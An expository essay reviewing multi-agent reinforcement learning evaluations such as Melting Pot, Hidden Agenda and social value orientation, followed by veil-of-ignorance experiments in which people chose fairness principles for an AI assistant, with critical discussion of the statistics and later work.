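DeepMind's Melting Pot is a set of tests that covers a much wider range of interactions among strangers than a cooking game with a shared reward does. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250, based on over 50 games.

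Each game is called a substrate and consists of a map, its objects and its rules. Researchers can train their agents on it as much as they like. These agents, the focal population, then play alongside a background population of agents they have never met. A substrate combined with a background population is called a scenario. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority and may have to adapt to the background agents' conventions.

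In Coop Mining, for example, a player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, but mining gold takes exactly two players and gives each a reward of 8. In one scenario, a focal agent joins five strangers, only one of whom mines gold. The agent can do well by finding the gold miner and staying close.

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the m focal agents:

R = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the focal agents.

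If three focal agents earn 10, 7 and 4, the return is 7, whatever the strangers earn. Melting Pot then rescales the results so that the worst agent tested scores 0 and the best scores 1. The comparison usually includes an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test.

The results of the 2021 version show how misleading tests among familiar agents can be. In its Stag Hunt game, players do best by hunting a stag together, but anyone who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safe but pays less. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent learning, to maximise either their own reward or the group's:

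| Agents | Among themselves | Strangers, test 1 | Strangers, test 2 | Strangers, test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own reward | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| Trained on shared reward | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| Acting at random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The agents trained on shared reward looked much better than those trained on their own reward until they were tested with unfamiliar partners. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative partners could take advantage of them. But training on an agent's own reward isn't always better. Agapiou and colleagues report that only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random in Clean Up, where players pick berries that stop growing unless someone cleans a river.

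The off-the-shelf agents scored close to random on Collaborative Cooking, a Melting Pot environment similar to Overcooked. In one scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of a competent cook. These results are weak evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar partners, because Leibo and colleagues found in the 2021 version that agents did no better than random even with their training partners, so they had never learned to cook.

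A high score doesn't prove cooperation either. In one scenario of a mushroom-eating game, the best approach for a newcomer is to exploit four generous strangers. Melting Pot's designers therefore suggest also measuring how the background population's rewards change and how equally its members share them. These measures matter if the background population represents people.

Everett co-authored papers on two games in the Melting Pot suite, Allelopathic Harvest and Hidden Agenda. In Allelopathic Harvest, players benefit from planting the same colour of berry but disagree about which colour. The acknowledgements of the 2021 Melting Pot paper thank Everett, Strouse, McKee and Edward Hughes for contributing to the development of the substrates. Everett is not a listed author of that paper, or one of the 17 listed on *Melting Pot 2.0*.

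### Partners with hidden aims

In the games so far, an agent may not know its partner's habits, but it knows what kind of game they are playing. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) removed that certainty in *Hidden Agenda*, a game inspired by *Among Us*. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one impostor tries to freeze them, and only the impostor knows everyone's role. The players periodically gather to vote, and anyone who receives at least half the votes goes to jail. They can't talk, but they can see each other's votes and change their own.

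Kopparapu and colleagues helped the agents learn by having them predict the other players' roles during training and correcting their predictions. The impostor came to dominate in five of ten training runs, while the crewmates won mainly by voting in three and mainly by collecting fuel in two. When the agents weren't trained to predict roles, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs.

Where crewmates won by collecting fuel, they tended to work in pairs, and members of a pair often voted the same way. Kopparapu and colleagues compare this to the "buddy system" that human players use. A simpler explanation is that agents standing next to each other see the same things. The five agents always trained together in fixed roles, so the experiment tested whether they could work out the role of a familiar player rather than a stranger. Melting Pot added a test with strangers by mixing new crewmates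 and impostors into the game.

### Agents with differing concern for others

Everett was also one of the authors of *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), which tried another way of producing varied partners. The researchers gave each agent a different level of concern for others, expressed as an angle θ. An agent with reward r, whose fellow players average r̄, learns to maximise

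r cos θ + r̄ sin θ.

An agent with an angle of 0° values only its own reward. At 60°, it gives its own reward a weight of 0.5 and the others' average a weight of 0.87. At −15°, it is slightly spiteful and gains when others lose. Agents with different angles learned clearly different behaviour, while a comparison group of purely selfish agents mostly behaved alike.

The researchers then trained new, selfish agents as best responses to each group and tested them on Melting Pot scenarios. They also tried Fictitious Co-Play with each group. Scores run from 0 to 1:

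| Game | Varied partners | Varied partners, Fictitious Co-Play | Selfish partners | Selfish partners, Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | **0.876** | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | **0.745** | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | **0.783** |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | **0.846** |

Varied concern for others produced the best result only in Stag Hunt, where the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Its lead of 0.02 is hard to rely on, because scores differed by up to 0.08 in the prisoner's dilemma even though all four agents defected against everyone. Madhushani and colleagues could not explain those differences. Fictitious Co-Play helped a great deal in the mushroom game but little or not at all elsewhere, so its success in the kitchen doesn't guarantee success in other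 games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent failed, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The training partners varied in generosity, but none of them responded to how the agent treated them, and against such partners defection always scores more. Some of the test partners, however, played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Over ten rounds with such a partner, constant cooperation scores 30 and constant defection only 14. The agent couldn't learn from its training partners that cooperation might score more.

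This may also explain why larger populations didn't help in HarvestPatch. Varied partners are useful only if they call for different responses, and in HarvestPatch an individual can always gain in the short term by picking greedily.

### Newer work with planners and language models

Researchers have also used AI to organise groups of strangers rather than take part in them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) cites work by McKee and others in which an AI system encouraged cooperation by recommending changes to social connections. The 2026 study trains its own planner to allocate shared resources across a network. The planner learns from simulated participants that change strategy according to a fixed formula, so real people would still be unfamiliar partners.

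The problem takes a different form for language models, which learn from many people's writing and in this respect are closer to behavioural cloning than to self-play. Even so, Li and colleagues found that models' negotiating tactics did not match people's, which fits the evidence from the kitchen experiments that imitating people isn't enough to make an agent their best partner. In Melting Pot's terms, the hostile players in Duffy and colleagues' persuasion tests were a single background population, and the same lies might work better or worse on another.

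These results are consistent with the earlier findings, but they don't show that language models fail with strangers for the same reasons. A more direct test would have the same model play the same game with copies of itself, with other models and with people. O'Neill and colleagues' games with and without human players are close to this test.

Even an agent that adapts perfectly to its partner might do harm. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will serve its partner's preferences or welfare, and that the partner's own aims may be harmful. They suggest using data on human preferences to correct the agent before release. A key question, they say, is then how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, a problem that doesn't arise when two cooks share a reward.

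## Experiments in which people choose principles for an AI assistant

People who disagree about what an assistant should do may still agree on a fair way to decide, such as choosing a principle before they know how it will affect them. In 2023, Everett and seven co-authors tested this approach on more than 2,000 people with a game about harvesting trees.

### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

The veil of ignorance comes from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the American philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion, though they know general facts about economics and psychology. Rawls considered the resulting agreement fair because nobody can choose principles that favour their own position.

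Rawls predicted that people in this position would protect the worst-off. They would secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then allow inequalities only if these most benefited the least advantaged, a rule called the difference principle. The strategy that leads to this rule, maximin, is to choose the principle whose worst outcome is best.

The economist John Harsanyi expected people to maximize the average instead. As Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, explains, Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of becoming anyone and wants the highest expected utility. If person i receives xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is how much that is worth to them, the two choosers look for the principle with the highest value of

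Rawls: min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Harsanyi: (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ), summed over all n people.

Here is an invented example with four fields and an AI assistant that can help with the harvest:

| Principle | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 15.5 | 4 |
| Maximization | 4 | 8 | 30 | 44 | **21.5** | 4 |
| Prioritarian | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 18 | **10** |

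Rawls's chooser takes the prioritarian principle, because its minimum is 10, compared with 4 under maximization. Harsanyi's chooser takes maximization, at least if every tree is worth the same to them. But the first few trees may matter more than later ones. If each doubling of the harvest is worth the same, u is the logarithm of x, and the average utility is 2.66 under maximization and 2.80 under the prioritarian principle, so Harsanyi's chooser also takes the prioritarian principle. So when people choose to help the worst-off, we can't tell from the choice alone whether they followed maximin or were just being careful about their own harvest.

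Philosophers still dispute which prediction is right. Johan Gustafsson argued that people behind the veil would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson's models apply individual rationality to collective choices in a way that assumes utilitarianism from the start. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects a version of Harsanyi's assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

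### Gabriel's proposal for AI

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, brought the veil into the debate about alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that developers should look for a fair way to select principles rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, so building in one theory would impose one group's doctrine on everyone else. Gabriel considers three methods: building on values with worldwide support, such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind the veil; and combining people's views through voting and discussion.

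Gabriel thought that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggested more tentatively that they might want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In a strong version of this last idea, an AI system would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people. Gabriel also expected people to choose different principles for, say, a personal assistant and a welfare system. These were predictions about a thought experiment, and nobody had yet asked real people to choose.

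### The harvesting game

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, did so. Laura Weidinger and Kevin McKee share first authorship, and Everett is the third author. The basic experiment took about 11 minutes online and worked as follows:

1. Participants learned that they belonged to a group of four people, each with a field to harvest. Some fields had many trees and others few, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus.
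2. They read about two principles for the group's AI assistant. Under the maximization principle it would "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields. Under the prioritarian principle it would help the players who started out worst off.
3. The control group learned which fields they had. The others stayed behind the veil.
4. Each participant chose a principle, knowing that the choice would remain anonymous.
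5. Participants saw the harvest as a bar chart and explained in their own words why they had chosen the principle.
6. They then got a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round.

Participants then answered a short questionnaire about risk and politics. The other three "people" were computer programs. The researchers disclosed this at the end and paid everyone the full harvest bonus of £1.50, so nobody lost money by being generous.

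Weidinger and colleagues ran five versions of the experiment. In study 3, participants steered a figure around a field for a minute while the assistant moved between fields. The assistant followed one of four preset routes for each principle, so the experiment is about how people choose a principle, not how to make an AI system obey one.

### What people chose

The researchers recruited 2,508 people and excluded those who got a comprehension question wrong, leaving 2,101. The results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another choose a principle, the odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) for the first group and 0.67 (40 to 60) for the second. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25. The first group is only 1.5 times as likely to choose the principle, so odds ratios can make an effect look larger than it is.

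| Study | What was special about it | People analysed | Odds ratio for the prioritarian choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" as labels | 196 | Not significant (p = 0.21) | – |

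People behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle significantly more often in the first four studies, although the result in Study 4 was only just significant (p = 0.049). The ratio of 9.3 is the least reliable because it comes from a small sample and has a very wide interval. In the two large preregistered studies, the ratio was between 2 and 3.

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the results but no verbal description of either principle. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to reason morally without such a description. That is plausible, but study 5 was small, and a result that misses significance doesn't prove there was no effect. To establish that wording matters, the researchers would have to compare choices made with and without the descriptions in one large experiment.

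Public accounts of the study omit this exception. Gabriel and McKee (2023) write in DeepMind's announcement, *How can we build human values into AI?*, that people who did not know their position preferred to help the disadvantaged in all five variations. This may be true of those people taken alone, but in study 5 they did not differ significantly from the control group. Dolan (2023) wrongly reports in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"* that the effect itself was consistent across all five studies.

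### Whether they kept their choice

Rawls thought that people would still accept principles chosen behind the veil after it lifted. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues looked at participants who had benefited from their chosen principle but whose new field would get no help under it. Someone with a sparse field might have chosen the prioritarian principle, for example, and then moved to a dense one. In study 2, these participants kept their original choice at the following rates:

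| Original choice | Behind the veil | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 66% | 30% |
| Maximization | 29% | 33% |

The veil therefore made people more likely to keep their choice only if they had chosen to help the worst-off. For both principles combined, the odds ratio for keeping a choice was 8.6 in study 1, 3.8 in study 2 and 3.3 in study 3. Studies 4 and 5 showed no significant difference.

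Part of the gap may come from who chose the principle initially. The control participants in the top row had known that their fields were poor, so many of them probably chose the prioritarian principle because it benefited them, and dropped it when it no longer did. People behind the veil had no such reason. But if this explanation were right, they should also have been more likely than the control group to stick with maximization, and they weren't.

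The new round was also hypothetical, so keeping a principle cost nobody any money. In study 3, the researchers left a further 421 of the 707 participants out of this analysis. This was sensible, because a clumsy player with a dense field could end up with the smallest harvest and so have a different reason to change principles. But it removed about 60% of the sample, and the interval for the remaining players runs from 1.1 to 10.5.

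### Fairness or caution

Weidinger and colleagues also examined why people behind the veil protected the worst-off. Raters who did not know each participant's group checked the participants' written explanations for ideas of fairness or equality. In study 1, such ideas accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard measure of statistical fit. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for at most 2.5%. The researchers concluded that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

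This comparison is uneven because the risk questions measured a general attitude, while participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the harvest. Someone who has just helped the worst-off is likely to call that fair, whatever the original motive. One participant mentioned not knowing which field was coming and added, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". That could be a moral reason, a way to limit risk, or both.

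The smaller studies also complicate the proposal that the veil makes people think about fairness, which in turn leads them to help the worst-off. In study 5, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group but did not choose the prioritarian principle significantly more often. In study 4, they chose the principle more often, but the difference in mentions of fairness was not significant (p = 0.06). When the other players are bots, only the participant can gain from the prioritarian principle, so caution is a natural explanation for choosing it. Even then, mentions of fairness predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did (29.8% against 8.9%).

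An earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that fairness motivates people's choices. People behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Caution about one's own income can't explain that difference. A future version of the harvesting game could use the same comparison instead of relying on what people say about their motives.

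### Limits of the game

Participants had only two principles to choose from. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and others found support for hybrids, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the total. In the invented example, a hybrid might produce harvests of 9, 10, 26 and 37. The mean would be 20.5 and the minimum 9, each one tree below the best available. Many people might prefer this to the result of either principle alone. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing hybrids, along with principles such as giving everyone equal benefits or equal time with the assistant.

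The choice of options matters because people behind the veil don't always favour the worst-off. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that reasoning behind a veil leads people to favour the greater good. People made different kinds of decisions in that study and in the harvesting game, so neither result refutes the other, but together they make it risky to predict what people would choose for, for example, an AI system in a hospital.

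All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and had completed at least 200 earlier online studies. Some of them may well have guessed that the other players were not human. Study 4 partly addresses this concern. When the researchers told participants the truth, the veil still affected their first choice, but not whether they kept it. Weidinger and colleagues point out that other veil experiments have given fairly stable results across cultures, but in a joint statement that Dolan quotes, Weidinger, McKee and Gabriel call for tests in more regions and with other uses of AI.

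Participants had at most £1.50 at stake, so choosing fairness also cost them little. Someone who would give up a few pence for a stranger might choose differently if the assistant were allocating medical care or jobs. The finding that politics hardly mattered is encouraging, but it may not carry over to systems for taxes or welfare, which would bring out political disagreements that may not appear in a game about trees.

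### From what people choose to what is just

Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can't settle which principles are just. A majority could still choose badly behind the veil, and people who know their own circumstances could choose well. A more basic objection, published by Econlib (2014), is that agreements people actually made have some moral force, but agreements they would have made if they were ignorant of obvious facts about themselves have none. The second choice in the harvesting game offers a partial answer. Participants made it knowing their new field, so those who still supported the prioritarian principle didn't need ignorance to justify it. But a third of those who had chosen the principle behind the veil abandoned it when it stopped helping them.

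The experimental veil also hid much less than Rawls's. Participants did not know which field they had, but they knew their own wealth, politics and moral beliefs. Neuman doubts that people can ever set these aside, since a rich person behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Participants who faced four possible fields could also easily assume a one-in-four chance of each, as in Harsanyi's version of the choice. Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign such probabilities.

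Rawls also meant his principles for a society's major institutions, not for every small decision. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems now fall within that scope because they help decide who gets parole, welfare or a loan. On this view, the public should be able to learn how such systems work and accept the reasons for using them, and the systems should serve the least advantaged. The argument is stronger for a welfare algorithm than for a personal assistant that helps one user write emails.

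Who might be behind the veil is also unsettled. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that people who imagine themselves behind it rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, and worries that AI systems' social contract could leave out humans in the same way.

### Later uses of the veil and of public input

No independent replication of the harvesting study appears to have been published, and other researchers have mostly applied Rawls's ideas instead. Westerstrand's *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) turns the principles Rawls had already derived into guidelines for organisations. Basic liberties come first, so a developer could not justify mass surveillance by showing that it helped the poor. The harvesting game couldn't test this ranking because no one's liberty was at stake.

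Some computer scientists apply the veil of ignorance to the algorithm instead of the person who chooses its principles. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with hiring algorithms that learn without seeing applicants' demographic groups. In one version, the researchers then reveal the groups and adjust the system to help the third it serves worst. Revealing the groups matters because simply hiding them can backfire. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes a health-care algorithm that did not use race but used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

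Neuman asks whether a language model could choose the principles, since it has no class, race or sex. One proposed test gives a model invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans", to see whether it responds to the groups' circumstances or to familiar labels. Another compares a model that is told its position with one that isn't. Neuman would still limit such models to giving advice, because a principle can be common in their training texts without being just.

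Gabriel has continued to look for principles that people could justify to one another. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) treat alignment as dealing fairly with different people's claims, and argue that asking a system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it too little guidance. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could help identify principles for alignment.

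No developer appears to have used the veil to choose principles for a released system. In the closest experiment, which had no veil, Anthropic (2023) gathered public opinions through Polis, an online tool where people vote on each other's statements, and turned them into 75 principles for training a model. Participants broadly agreed on most statements, although Polis identified two separate groups of opinion. One principle was to choose the "most fair and impartial" response, but people can agree to that and still disagree about whether fairness means helping the worst-off.

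Anthropic wrote the principles for its current models itself. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says it aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". It also asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and to find the best response to all of them. This resembles the veil of ignorance in that Claude doesn't know who it is dealing with, but the people affected don't choose the rule.

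Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that neither crowdsourcing nor a written constitution gives an AI system enough legitimacy on questions where people reasonably disagree. A veil would not solve this problem by itself, because someone still has to decide who takes part and which principles they may choose from. Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus that their study was a proof of concept and that "democratically legitimate avenues" are required to set the principles that govern AI.
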